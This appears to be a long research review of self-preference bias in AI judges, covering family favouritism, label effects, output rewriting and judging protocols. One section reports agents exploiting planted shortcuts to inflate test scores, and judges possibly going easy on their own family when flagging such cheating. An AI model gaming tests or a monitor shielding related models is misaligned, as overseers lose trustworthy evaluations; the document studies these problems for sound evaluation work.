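The estimate of answer quality comes from the same judges that are under audit, so Awuni and colleagues also collected human labels. Three annotators compared 400 pairs without knowing which models had written them. The researchers excluded one annotator under criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 266 pairs, 248 of which were usable. On these pairs, a regression estimated that sharing a family with the judge raises an answer's log-odds of winning by 0.370, which multiplies the odds by about 1.45. Adding the human verdict to the regression raised this estimate slightly, to 0.382. The estimate should have fallen if the judges favored answers from their own family because people also found those answers better. The labels are noisy (Cohen's kappa between the two annotators was 0.48), so this check could miss small differences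 in quality.

Predictability accounts for more of the effect. The researchers calculated the probability each judge assigned to the first 400 characters of every answer. The average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for the others, which means a typical token had a probability of about 50% and 25%, respectively. Adding this difference to the regression produced the 61% reduction mentioned earlier, lowering the family effect from 0.299 to 0.116, though it remained significant.

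This does not prove that predictability causes the preference. Shared training data could make a relative's text both easier to predict and more appealing, and a judge may find good text predictable because it is good. Coefficients in this kind of regression can also change when a new variable is added, even if that variable has no causal role. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality fixed. Until someone runs that test, a large gap in predictability is best used as a warning sign, and only for judges that expose their token probabilities.

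Awuni and colleagues also measured how often the choice of judges changes the winner. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one candidate reached a different outcome from a balanced panel of one judge per family in 18.5% of comparisons. Not all of these differences can be attributed to family preference, because any change of judges changes some outcomes. An all-Gemma panel disagreed with the balanced panel on 58.3% of comparisons, mostly because Gemma tends to pick whichever answer comes first.

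### GPT and Claude as judges

All the judges in that study are open-weight models released in 2024. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) includes commercial judges and compares judges' scores with people's. Nine models from the Claude, GPT, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts. Three trained annotators scored every answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and correctness, and the nine models scored the same answers with the same instructions. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts a judge's score from the human score and the judge's general leniency, plus one bonus if the judge wrote the answer and another if a different model from its family did.

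The GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges did not, which fits the small bonus for Llama calculated above. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias toward their own answers, so a test for self-preference alone would not have flagged them, even though Claude judges as a group favored other Claude models. The bonuses are small, with a self-bias of around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they can change a ranking because most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0.

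This method depends on the quality of the human scores. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was low (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect), although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. Human scores also cannot fully separate bias from a judge's general preferences, but the estimates barely changed when Spiliopoulou and colleagues controlled for a preference for long answers. They also got similar results when they replaced the human scores with the average score from judges outside the family.

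### Whether factual verdicts are safer

A judge should have less room for favoritism when a question has a right answer than when it is a matter of taste. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. Seven AI agents were given small machine-learning tasks with a planted shortcut that raises the visible test score but fails on hidden data. Two judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read each run's record and decided whether the submitted solution exploited the shortcut. Both judges were also among the agents, as was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a judge's preference for its own model family could have hidden some cheating.

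The researchers therefore had GLM-5.2, whose model family had no agent in the test, judge all 1,258 runs again. It found cheating in 59.5% of them, compared with an average of 57.1% for the two original judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude. GLM-5.2 agreed with GPT-5.4 on 96.4% of runs and with Claude on 93.5%, while the original judges agreed with each other on 93.6%.

In a direct test for leniency, the GPT judge flagged 4.7 percentage points more runs than the Claude judge on agents from neither family. The gap was 5.6 points on the Claude agents and 2.2 on the GPT agent. Each judge was therefore slightly easier on its own family than the gap on the unrelated agents would predict, Claude by 0.8 points and GPT by 2.5. Neither figure is statistically significant, but the interval for GPT runs from −0.1 to 4.9, so the data do not rule out a bias of a few points.

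Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In a small human audit of deliberately difficult runs, the two judges agreed on 23 cases, and the annotators disagreed with them on 5 of those.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* contains evidence on the other side. Its judges saw one output and one yes-or-no criterion at a time. For programming, each criterion was a unit test from LiveCodeBench, and the judge had to decide whether the program would pass. The researchers counted how often a judge wrongly passed a program by a sibling and divided this by how often it wrongly passed one by an unrelated model, so a ratio of 1 means no preference. The ratio was 11.9 for GPT-5, 9.0 for its open-weight sibling GPT-oss-120B and 1.6 to 1.7 for two Claude 4.5 models. On medical conversations, where many criteria are matters of opinion, the ratios for these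 four judges were only 0.9 to 1.4. (The medical figures probably understate the bias, because the reference verdict was a vote of five judges that included the families under test.)

The large ratios need careful interpretation because GPT-5 judged 97% of the tests correctly, which means its ratio compares two small error rates. Strong models' failures are also subtler and so easier to miss. When the researchers grouped programs by how hard they were to judge, GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in the hardest group, so much of its apparent bias may be due to difficulty. Difficulty seems to explain less of GPT-5's apparent bias, because its ratio for its own programs fell from 20 but was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups.

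Spiliopoulou and colleagues found something similar in their human-scored data. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed more self-bias on correctness, which covers factual accuracy, than on most other qualities.

The results probably disagree because the judges could see different amounts of the evidence. In BaitBench, the judge received each solution's score on the hidden data, which fell sharply when the agent had cheated. In the programming test, the judge had to work out whether the code would pass, and a model that makes a certain mistake when writing code will probably overlook it when reading code. In a BaitBench task with random labels, the judges had to decide how far above 50% a score could be before it was suspicious, and their kappa was 0.52, compared with 0.87 overall. So for a factual verdict, it helps to put test results or a reference answer in the judge's prompt.

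### What counts as a different family

A judge from a different developer may still be related to the model it scores, since companies build on one another's models and train on one another's outputs. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had 12 models caption 4,500 pictures and score all the captions, then adjusted the scores for each judge's severity and each writer's quality. Four of the models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL and the Allen Institute's Molmo, contain a Qwen language model, and 9 of the 12 scores these four gave one another were above average. LLaVA-1.5 favored two later LLaVA models that reuse its components or training data. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favored each other, but Koyama and colleagues cannot say why because OpenAI does not publish what GPT-4o is made of.

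Goel and colleagues measure how similar two models' mistakes are, instead of relying on the models' ancestry. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, and err independently, will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. If the observed figure is 91%, halfway between 82% and 100%, their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and takes the models' confidence into account.

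In one study, nine judges decided without an answer key whether the answers of 39 models to 8,707 difficult exam questions were correct. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama scored 51%. The pattern extended beyond families. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like theirs, and the correlation between score and similarity of mistakes remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy. This fits the shared-belief explanation. Choosing a judge from another family reduces the bias only to the extent that the judge also makes different mistakes.

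### What an outside judge costs

The main drawback is lower accuracy. In the programming test, GPT-5 judged 97% of the unit tests correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 95%, and the best judge from any other family 79%. Using a judge from neither family to compare a GPT model with a Claude model would raise the error rate from about 4 per 100 verdicts to 21.

Running more tests can make up for some of that loss, but it does not reduce a judge's bonus for its own family. Suppose two models really pass 60% and 50% of the tests, and a judge errs equally often on passes and failures. The measured gap is then 9.4 points instead of 10 if the judge's error rate is 3%, and 5.8 points if it is 21%. Detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes about two and a half times as many tests.

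Weak judges make systematic errors that tend to hurt the strongest candidates. On the medical benchmark, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points too high relative to the vote of five judges, after correction for its general leniency. Gemma 3 27B, an outside judge, scored GPT-5 7.5 points too low. Using Gemma to avoid GPT-5's self-preference would have replaced one error with a larger one in the opposite direction. Qwen 3 235B was only 0.4 points too low, so a good outside judge existed in this case, although its own vote was one of the five.

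A developer whose model is ahead of all others may find no equally capable judge from another family. A weaker outside judge can still check answers against test results or a key, but on open-ended work it may miss the qualities that make the leading model better. The developer could use the strongest model from its own family as the judge and have an outside model score a sample of the same answers. If the two judges rank the candidates differently, or the gap between candidates is smaller than the extra score the first judge usually gives its own family, the ranking is not safe to publish.

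Judges from other model families may also become less independent. Goel and colleagues report that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable, so two leading models from rival companies can make the same mistakes. Their data are from early 2025, and the trend may have changed since. An evaluator can check for this by giving the candidate and the prospective judge a few hundred questions with known answers and counting how often both choose the same wrong one. Among judges of about equal accuracy, the one that shares the fewest errors with the candidate is the best choice, whoever made it.

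## Removing author labels and rewriting outputs

When the only judge good enough for a task is related to one of the candidates, the evaluator can still try to hide who wrote each answer. Deleting names and other labels takes a few lines of code. Rewriting the answers to disguise their authors' style takes extra model calls and may change what the answers claim, so it makes sense to delete the labels first and measure how much bias is left.

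### What a label does by itself

Chae and colleagues measured the effect of labels on material that has no writing style. They used 200 one-sentence story constraints, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of the 20 constraints they considered most useful for a single story. None of the 300 selections contained text the models had written for the task, but the selections still differed by model. A simple classifier using only the list of constraints in each selection identified the right model for 152 of the 300, compared with about 30 expected by chance.

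The same ten models then scored every selection three times, without labels, from 1 to 7 on four criteria such as originality and coherence. A regression estimated how many points a judge adds to its own selections, after allowing for the judge's severity and the quality of the selections. The estimate was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. Chae and colleagues excluded these two because at least 81% of their scores on every criterion fell on two neighboring numbers. Judges that barely vary their scores can create the appearance of self-preference. For example, if a judge makes poor selections and gives everything about 5.5, it scores its own selections higher than the other judges do, so it appears to favor itself.

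Individual judges can be biased even when the average effect is near zero. In a further check on all ten judges, Chae and colleagues let the effect differ from judge to judge. The average was still 0.18, but its confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, and the individual effects had a standard deviation of 0.41 points. Some judges probably favor their own selections, while others mark them down.

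The researchers then added labels. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, that the judge had scored nearly equally without labels. The judge rated each selection separately, sometimes introduced as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model", regardless of which model had made it. The self-label raised scores by 0.29 points for coherence, 0.32 for tellability (whether the story has a point worth telling), 0.53 for originality and 0.57 for dimensionality (whether the constraints depend on one another). Actual authorship hardly mattered, since under the self-label the judge's own selections averaged 4.92 and those of other models 4.91.

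All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own than to those labeled as another model's. Compared with their unlabeled scores, six judges raised the scores of selections labeled as their own and lowered the rest. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the first group by 0.28 and left the others unchanged, while GPT-5.5 left the first group unchanged and lowered the others by 0.34. Removing labels is better than telling judges that another model wrote everything. That would make most judges score 0.2 to 0.5 points lower, and their scores would no longer be comparable with one another or with earlier unlabeled runs.

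To see whether labels also affect judgments of prose, Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals written by the ten models. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not a judge, first rewrote them in a uniform style. The self-label raised the overall score by 0.20 on a ten-point scale, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. These shifts are smaller relative to the scale than those for story constraints. The lower feasibility score suggests that a label changes what the judge expects of a text, which can count against the text on some criteria.

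### Labels that are easy to overlook

Unlike the phrase "your own selection", real model names carry reputations, so they can distort a comparison even when the judge has no stake in it. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) compared verdicts on the same texts under true and false names. Claude's name raised scores and Gemini's name lowered them, regardless of who had written the text. Claude marked its own texts down by 28 points when they carried Gemini's name, and Gemini added up to 21 points to texts that carried Claude's. Names affected the overall choice of the best text more than they affected detailed ratings of qualities such as conciseness.

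Other descriptions of the source have similar effects. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented sources to answers and found that judges most favored those credited to an expert, followed by a human, a language model, and an unknown source. When GPT-4o compared pieces of creative writing, swapping the labels "human" and "LLM" shifted its verdicts by 16%. Judges also favored answers dated 2025 over answers dated 1950. Deleting model names is therefore not enough if a date or a line such as "reference answer by a specialist" remains.

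Labels also affect how readily a model changes its answer when challenged. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models counterarguments to their answers and, in some runs, attributed the counterargument to the model itself. With this attribution, the models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often on average. The effect was positive for all seven but very small for some, such as Llama 3.1 8B at 0.5 points.

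A conversation can reveal authorship without any label. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models rated an action more favorably when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Stating outright that the model was the author had little effect.

Removing author labels has been tested in debates between models, where several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) studied cases where a copy disagreed with its peer, and subtracted the rate at which it kept its own answer from the rate at which it adopted the peer's. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on MMLU, the difference was 0.608 with the answers labeled as its own and the peer's, and 0.024 without the labels. The labels mostly made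 models defer to others, the opposite of self-preference.

Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model. A debater starts with a weight on each answer according to how strongly it believes it, and reading the two answers adds to those weights. The label determines how much it adds. Suppose the debater starts with 3 on its own answer and 2 on the peer's, and the marked answers then add 1 and 4. The totals are 4 and 6, so it adopts the peer's answer with probability 0.6 and keeps its own with probability 0.4, a difference of +0.2. Without marks, both answers add the same amount, say 2.5. The totals become 5.5 and 4.5, and the difference is −0.1. In general,

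difference = [(belief in the peer's answer − belief in its own) + (weight of the peer label − weight of the self label)] / sum of all weights.

Hiding author labels removes the bias that comes from knowing who wrote an answer, but not the bias that comes from believing one answer more. In debates between copies of one model, the belief bias averages out to about zero because neither side is systematically more convinced. A judge that compares its own answer with another model's usually believes its own more, so anonymity will work much better in these debates than in most judging.

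### Hidden names and ordinary prose

Neither the constraint experiment nor the test on research proposals shows what happens with ordinary text. The selections in the constraint experiment carried only a faint signature, which a classifier could find but the judges may not have noticed, whereas a full answer contains many of its author's habits. In the proposal test, Chae and colleagues compared proposals that the judge had already scored as equal without labels, so any self-preference in those unlabeled scores was built into the matching.

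Ansari and colleagues have a more direct test. On 200 of their medical questions, the eight judges ranked the same answers twice, once without names and once with the name of the model that wrote each answer. Without names, the judges placed their own answers 1.24 positions higher than the other judges placed them. With names, the figure was 1.15. Revealing the names reduced the bias by 0.094 positions, or about 8%, and hiding them therefore brought no improvement at all. (Only Claude Opus 5 showed a reduction that was statistically significant by itself.)

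This is consistent with the finding that "your own selection" moves scores. A model name works as a self-label only if the judge recognizes the name as its own, and it can also bring in a competitor's reputation. The result means that nearly all of the bias in these medical rankings came from the text or from the judges' views of good medicine. Without physicians' ratings, we cannot tell how much of that bias was a mistake.

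Deleting author names is still worthwhile because it is easy and removes reputation effects. But evaluators should not claim that a comparison is unbiased just because it was blind.

### Changing two words

Mahbub and Feng tried to remove signs of authorship from the text itself. They used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test with four-option multiple-choice questions about passages of around 4,200 words. Five models, from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B up to DeepSeek-V3, answered the test's 2,086 validation questions and gave a short reason for each choice. The same models then judged pairs of answers, given the passage, the question, and the reason for each choice.

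The researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one choice was correct, so every verdict was either right or wrong. They showed each pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order. They were most interested in cases where the judge's own answer was wrong, and the stronger models did relatively badly on those. DeepSeek-V3's win rate against the other models was 73% by its own verdicts and 66% by the answer key. The weaker models tended to underrate themselves.

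In a separate prompt, the researchers asked each judge which of the two answers it had written. The correlation of 0.63 mentioned earlier, between identifying an answer as its own and preferring it, comes from 6,669 verdicts on cases where the judge was wrong. It does not rule out the explanation by Davidson and colleagues that a model identifies the answer it prefers as its own. Mahbub and Feng therefore altered the text to see whether recognition and preference would decrease together.

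Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, picked two words in the judge's reason and replaced them with synonyms, avoiding very common words and words from the question. The competitor's answer stayed the same. The idea comes from software that detects machine-written text, which relies on the fact that even slight rewording makes a model's own text noticeably less predictable to that model.

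For the five original judges, Mahbub and Feng present the results as charts without printed values. Recognition fell, more so for the stronger models, and accuracy on the cases where the judge was wrong rose for all five. They print numbers for four further judges, in percent:

| Judge | Picks the right answer over its own wrong one: original | After two synonyms | Identifies its own answer: original | After two synonyms |
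|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.8 | 33.5 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 28.8 | 32.2 | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3 | 31.4 | 76.2 | 72.9 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6 | 63.9 | 46.2 | 42.8 |

Accuracy rose by between 3 and 7 points, but three of the four judges still chose their own wrong answer about two times in three. The link with recognition is also weaker than it looks in the charts. Mistral Small hardly ever identified its own answer to begin with, and its recognition fell by only about one point, yet its accuracy rose the most, so recognition can't be the main reason it prefers its own answers.

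Part of the gain could also come from Mahbub and Feng's choice to measure accuracy only on consistent verdicts. For example, if a judge consistently picks its own wrong answer in 60 of 100 cases, consistently picks the right one in 20, and changes its verdict with the order of the answers in the other 20, its accuracy is 20 out of 80, or 25%. If the synonyms make its verdicts inconsistent in ten cases it used to get wrong, accuracy rises to 20 out of 70, or 28.6%, with no additional correct verdicts. Anyone repeating the test should report the share of inconsistent verdicts before and after the synonyms are introduced.

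### Did the synonyms make the answers worse?

If replacing two words damaged the judge's answer, the judge would pick it less often for an ordinary reason. Mahbub and Feng checked this in two ways. In the first check, each judge also evaluated pairs by two other models, with and without the synonyms. The judges changed their preferences much more when their own answer had been altered than when they were third parties. (This result, too, appears only as a chart.)

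In the other check, 30 people compared 500 answers before and after the change, without knowing which version was which. Five people rated each pair, giving 2,500 judgments, and they showed no preference. If the judgments are treated as independent, this many would usually reveal a split as small as 53 to 47. The lack of preference is therefore good evidence that the synonyms did no damage that readers notice.

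The third-party check is less conclusive about the cause. It shows that altering a text affects the judgments of the model that wrote it more than those of other judges, but this would also happen if judges favored text they could easily predict. Swapping words lowers a text's predictability most for the model that wrote it, and the detection software relies on that same predictability. The experiment therefore supports altering the text under either explanation, but it does not show that the bias works through recognition.

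Other evidence for recognition is also correlational. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the nine open-weight judges favored their own programs more strongly when they identified them as their own, with a ratio of 1.88 on those programs. But a judge may identify a program as its own because it finds the program convincing.

The synonyms alter the judge's own answer whether it is right or wrong, so they can also lower accuracy. Over all pairs with exactly one correct answer, accuracy rose for six of nine judges, by as much as 5.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell by 1.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-V3 must have lost more by doubting its own correct answers than it gained by rejecting its wrong ones, a loss that an evaluation of only the wrong answers would miss.

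### Restyled code

Programs are a useful test because a computer can check that a rewrite still works. Mahbub and Feng had Qwen3-Coder-480B rewrite programming solutions by Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B in a different style, for example by turning a loop into a single expression. They ran both versions on each problem's test cases and discarded the 2% whose output had changed. Each Llama model then judged its own failed solution against a correct solution from one of six other models.

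Accuracy rose in eight of the twelve combinations and stayed the same in the other four. Against GPT-3.5, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B rose from 22.7% to 54.5%. But the samples are so small that its rise from 66.7% to 83.3% against Llama 3.2 1B could be a single verdict out of six. Recognition fell in only seven of the twelve combinations, and it rose slightly against GPT-3.5, where accuracy more than doubled. Restyling the code helped these judges, but probably not just by hiding the author. It may also have made them read the code afresh instead of following a familiar pattern, although nobody has tested that.

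### When the judge rewrites its competitor

Mahbub and Feng found that the bias increased when judges paraphrased the competitor's answer, although removing the difference in style might be expected to reduce the bias more than a slight change of style does. The judges identified their own answers more often than before, and they preferred their own wrong answers more often. The charts again show the direction of these changes without printed figures.

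Their explanation is that the only difference left between the answers was the option each one chose. A judge can work out the question again and identify the answer that agrees with its conclusion as its own. It can decide which answer is better in the same way.

This explanation is plausible, but a simpler one may account for part of the result. A model may weaken an argument it disagrees with when paraphrasing it, and the human raters compared only the synonym versions, so their ratings don't rule this out. Paraphrases by an uninvolved model would have distinguished the two explanations.

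To compare the effects of style and belief, the researchers made new pairs in which the judge's wrong choice came with a reason in the competitor's words, and the competitor's correct choice came with a reason in the judge's words. A judge that follows its beliefs should stick to its wrong choice, and one that follows style should switch to the correct one. The three stronger models switched more often. The two weaker ones became less accurate, because the competitor's reason made them more confident in their own wrong choice.

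Mahbub and Feng conclude that strong models prefer their own style enough to go against their original choice. But both outcomes would also occur if judges preferred better reasoning. A strong model probably argues for the correct option better than its competitor did, and a weak model probably finds a stronger competitor's defense of its wrong option better than its own. Mahbub and Feng acknowledge that they did not control for persuasiveness. A simple control would be to show the crossed pairs to judges that wrote neither part.

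*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) provides independent evidence that a judge's beliefs can override its prompt. It replaced the reference answers that judges were told to grade against with different ones. The judges then graded less accurately, because they often relied on their own knowledge instead. This loss almost disappeared when the replacement matched what the judge believed, so the judges could follow the instruction and failed mainly when they disagreed with the reference. Putting a correct answer in the prompt helps with factual verdicts, but it is therefore least reliable on questions the judge would itself get wrong.

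A rewrite that keeps the meaning also keeps the wrong option, so it can at best remove the extra votes that come from style. Mahbub and Feng did not use the control with other models' inferior answers, so their figures don't show how many extra votes came from style.

### A neutral model rewrites both answers

Mahbub and Feng altered one answer at a time and left open what happens when both change. Chen and colleagues had already tested this. For pairs of models answering AlpacaEval questions, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous". The researchers then removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel of gold judges and compared the DBG scores before and after rewriting. These are the results they single out, in percentage points:

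| Judge | Style after rewriting | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base version | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat version | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, chat version | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The score fell in every case but never reached zero, which fits the view that style accounts for part of the bias and content for the rest. But the changes for the two large models are small. With 500 questions, the drop from 2.0 to 1.2 corresponds to four verdicts.

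The large drop for Llama 3.1 8B has another possible explanation. A judge that votes almost at random gets a high DBG score when its own answers are poor, as the smallest Qwen model did. If DeepSeek-V3 improved the poorer answers while rewriting them, the competing answers became closer in quality, and the DBG score would have fallen without any change in the judge. For example, if the judge's answers deserved 30% of the wins before the rewrite and 43% after it, the DBG score of a judge that voted at random would fall from 20 to 7.

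To show that rewriting preserved meaning, Chen and colleagues converted answers by Llama 3.1 70B into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content, and plotted them before and after rewriting. The two sets overlapped. This check would catch a rewrite that changed the subject, but it could miss a changed number or a dropped "not", which can reverse an answer while barely changing its embedding.

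In one test, a neutral model rewrote both answers. The result is encouraging, but the test lacked the control with other models' inferior answers and used styles that few evaluators would choose. A plain, uniform style is the obvious candidate for real use. Chae and colleagues applied something like it to their research proposals, but they did not measure self-preference before and after.

### A working procedure

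The evaluator first removes everything that identifies an author, including model and company names, phrases such as "your earlier answer", dates, and descriptions of the source. Models sometimes name themselves in their answers, so a search for a list of names should cover the answers as well as the prompt. The judge should receive the answers in a new conversation, as material from the user, under neutral headings such as "Answer 1" and "Answer 2" that are assigned at random.

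The next step is to make formatting uniform, which a script can do without a model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with and without markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type. People preferred the markdown version in 57% of pairs. Four of the five judges preferred it in 73% to 97% of pairs, and the fifth, GPT-4o, did so in 53%. Converting every answer to plain paragraphs removes this advantage and one of the more obvious clues to authorship.

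The evaluator should now measure the excess self-preference again, using the control described earlier, and rewrite the outputs only if it is large. The judge must not do the rewriting, because its paraphrases made the bias worse in the experiment by Mahbub and Feng. A candidate shouldn't do it either, since the other answers would take on its style. The best choice is a model that is neither a judge nor a candidate and comes from a different family from all of them. The rewriter used by Chae and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not fully meet this standard because one of the judges was from the same family.

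For actual grading, it is better to rewrite every answer than only the judge's own. Rewriting only the judge's answer helps isolate a cause in an experiment, but any loss of quality then affects only that candidate, and the affected candidate changes with the judge. If one model rewrites all the answers with the same prompt, every judge reads the same texts. The small losses of quality should also be similar for all candidates, though those with a distinctive style may still lose more.

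The rewriting prompt should ask the model to keep every claim, figure and expression of doubt, to leave mistakes uncorrected, and to keep the length about the same. Judges reward length. In the medical answers that Ansari and colleagues studied, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.3 positions better. If the prompt doesn't tell the model to leave mistakes in place, it will repair the weakest answers, and the evaluation will partly measure the rewriter's ability.

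How to check that a rewrite kept the original meaning depends on the task. For programs, the evaluator can run the tests on both versions and discard pairs whose results differ, as Mahbub and Feng did. For questions with known answers, a script can extract and compare the final answers from both versions, and the share of correct answers should not change. For open-ended text, another model can list claims that appear in only one version, a script can compare names and numbers, and a person can read a sample. A judge unrelated to the candidates should also compare some pairs of candidates' answers before and after rewriting. If its verdicts change about as often as the related judge's, the rewrite has changed the quality of the answers rather than only hiding their authors.

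Mahbub and Feng use this comparison to choose between ways to disguise the text, such as replacing four words or adding spelling errors. A good method changes the verdicts of the model that wrote the text much more than those of a third-party judge. The evaluator should also repeat the measurements from the original audit, especially how often the judge still picks its own answer when that answer is better. This last measurement would have shown DeepSeek-V3's 2.8-point loss.

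Rewriting is unsuitable when the judge has to grade style. A uniform rewrite removes most of what distinguishes a good short story, a fluent translation or a readable program. Sometimes the grade can be split. For replies to customers, the related judge could grade accuracy on the rewritten texts while a judge from a different model family grades tone on the originals. If the grade cannot be split, the evaluator can still delete author labels, but has to rely on a different judge or on people to address the remaining bias.

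The relative increase in model calls from rewriting depends on how the judge works. With eight candidates and 500 questions, there are 4,000 answers, and rewriting each one and having a model check the result takes 8,000 calls. Judging all pairs in both orders takes 28,000 calls, so the preparation adds about 29%. Grading each answer once takes only 4,000 calls, so the preparation triples the total to 12,000. A rewrite also takes more compute than a verdict, because the model has to write out the whole answer instead of just a "1" or "2". But the evaluator can store the rewritten answers, so a second judge adds only the compute for its own verdicts.

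## Changing how the judge reaches its verdict

An evaluator can change how the judge reaches its verdict when no other model is accurate enough to replace it and the answers can't be rewritten because the task depends on style. The evaluator can prompt the judge to work through criteria, to reason in writing first, or to disregard authorship. These prompt changes take little effort. An evaluator with access to the judge's weights can also alter the computation inside the model.

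### One criterion at a time

A judge that favors its own answer for how it looks may also rate the answer's other qualities more highly. Yang and colleagues, who measured bias on pairs of equally good answers, designed a protocol to prevent this. The judge must choose A or B separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The majority of the five choices decides the verdict, and the judge sees every pair in both orders. Yang and colleagues tested the protocol on the four models with the strongest bias toward their own answers and report that it reduced this bias by 31.5% on average.

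Their description of the baseline does not match their test. They say the baseline judge scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, and that comparing answers directly makes it harder for one attractive feature to raise every score. But the starting biases (0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, 0.226 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.181 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.152 for Gemma 3 27B) come from their pairwise audit, and the baseline prompt in their appendix is also pairwise. The test therefore compared a short pairwise prompt with a longer one, so the 31.5% does not measure the benefit of switching from separate scores to comparisons.

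The published prompt does not produce a majority vote either. It tells the judge to consider the five criteria, decide on overall quality, and reply with a single letter. The judge never writes down its five choices, so nobody can count them. An evaluator who wants to follow the protocol as described should have the judge print one letter for each criterion and count the letters with a script.

A counted majority would not guarantee a fair verdict, though. Suppose two answers are equally good, and the judge always picks its own on clarity but is unbiased on the other four criteria. Its answer then needs to win only two of those four, which happens 69% of the time. Counting a majority can also amplify a slight bias. If the judge picks its own answer with a probability of 55% on each of the five criteria, independently, that answer wins the majority 59% of the time.

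The average of 31.5% depends heavily on LongCat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, to about 0.09. The other three models improved by 19% on average if the 31.5% is the average of the four models' percentage reductions, but by only about 10% if it is the reduction in their average bias. One of the three, Gemma 3 12B, had failed the test of picking the better answer when the difference was obvious, and Yang and colleagues call the bias scores of such models practically meaningless.

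Chance explains very little of the effect, even though the test used the four most biased of the twenty models. The highest of twenty noisy scores tend to be partly lucky and usually fall on a repeat measurement, but the noise here is small. Each bias score has a standard error of about 0.022, while the twenty models' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14, so noise accounts for only 2% to 3% of the variance. On new questions, the four models' average bias of 0.217 would be expected to fall by about 0.005. Yang and colleagues also used the same pairs before and after, which further reduces the role of chance.

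Selecting models using one prompt is a more serious concern. If a judge's bias depends on the wording, the models that looked worst under one prompt will tend to look better under almost any other. Yang and colleagues tried one alternative, a prompt that asked for reasoning first, and it sometimes gave a slightly higher bias than the baseline. This suggests that new wording alone does not reduce the bias, but several paraphrases of the baseline prompt would have been a better control.

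The new prompt could also have lowered the score by making the judge less consistent, since only votes that stay the same in both orders count. If the longer prompt had made half of LongCat's consistent verdicts depend on the order, its self-vote rate would have dropped from 74.1% to 37.1% and its baseline from 43.4% to 21.7%, halving the measured bias without any change in what the model prefers. Yang and colleagues report that the judges still did well on obvious pairs, but a judge can pass that test and still give verdicts that depend on the order when pairs are close. Anyone who adopts the protocol should record both rates, not just the difference.

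The protocol's effect on judges that mark their own answers down is also unknown. Six of the twenty models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a bias below −0.08, and Yang and colleagues did not test the protocol on any of them.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a judge to reason in writing before it decides. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reported that this reduces self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues tested this with their control for ordinary misjudgment and found inconsistent benefits. Self-preference rose for the Qwen models, and it rose overall on MMLU.

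The table covers four judges on the MATH500 problems. Each cell gives the rate without reasoning and then with it, in percent.

| Judge | Picks its own wrong answer | Picks another model's wrong answer | Excess self-preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 → 16.2 | 37.6 → 23.5 | −4.7 → −7.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4 → 29.4 | 25.2 → 25.0 | −3.8 → 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.7 → 46.6 | 40.3 → 27.7 | 9.4 → 18.9 |
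| Qwen2.5 14B | 35.7 → 45.9 | 38.5 → 27.5 | −2.8 → 18.4 |

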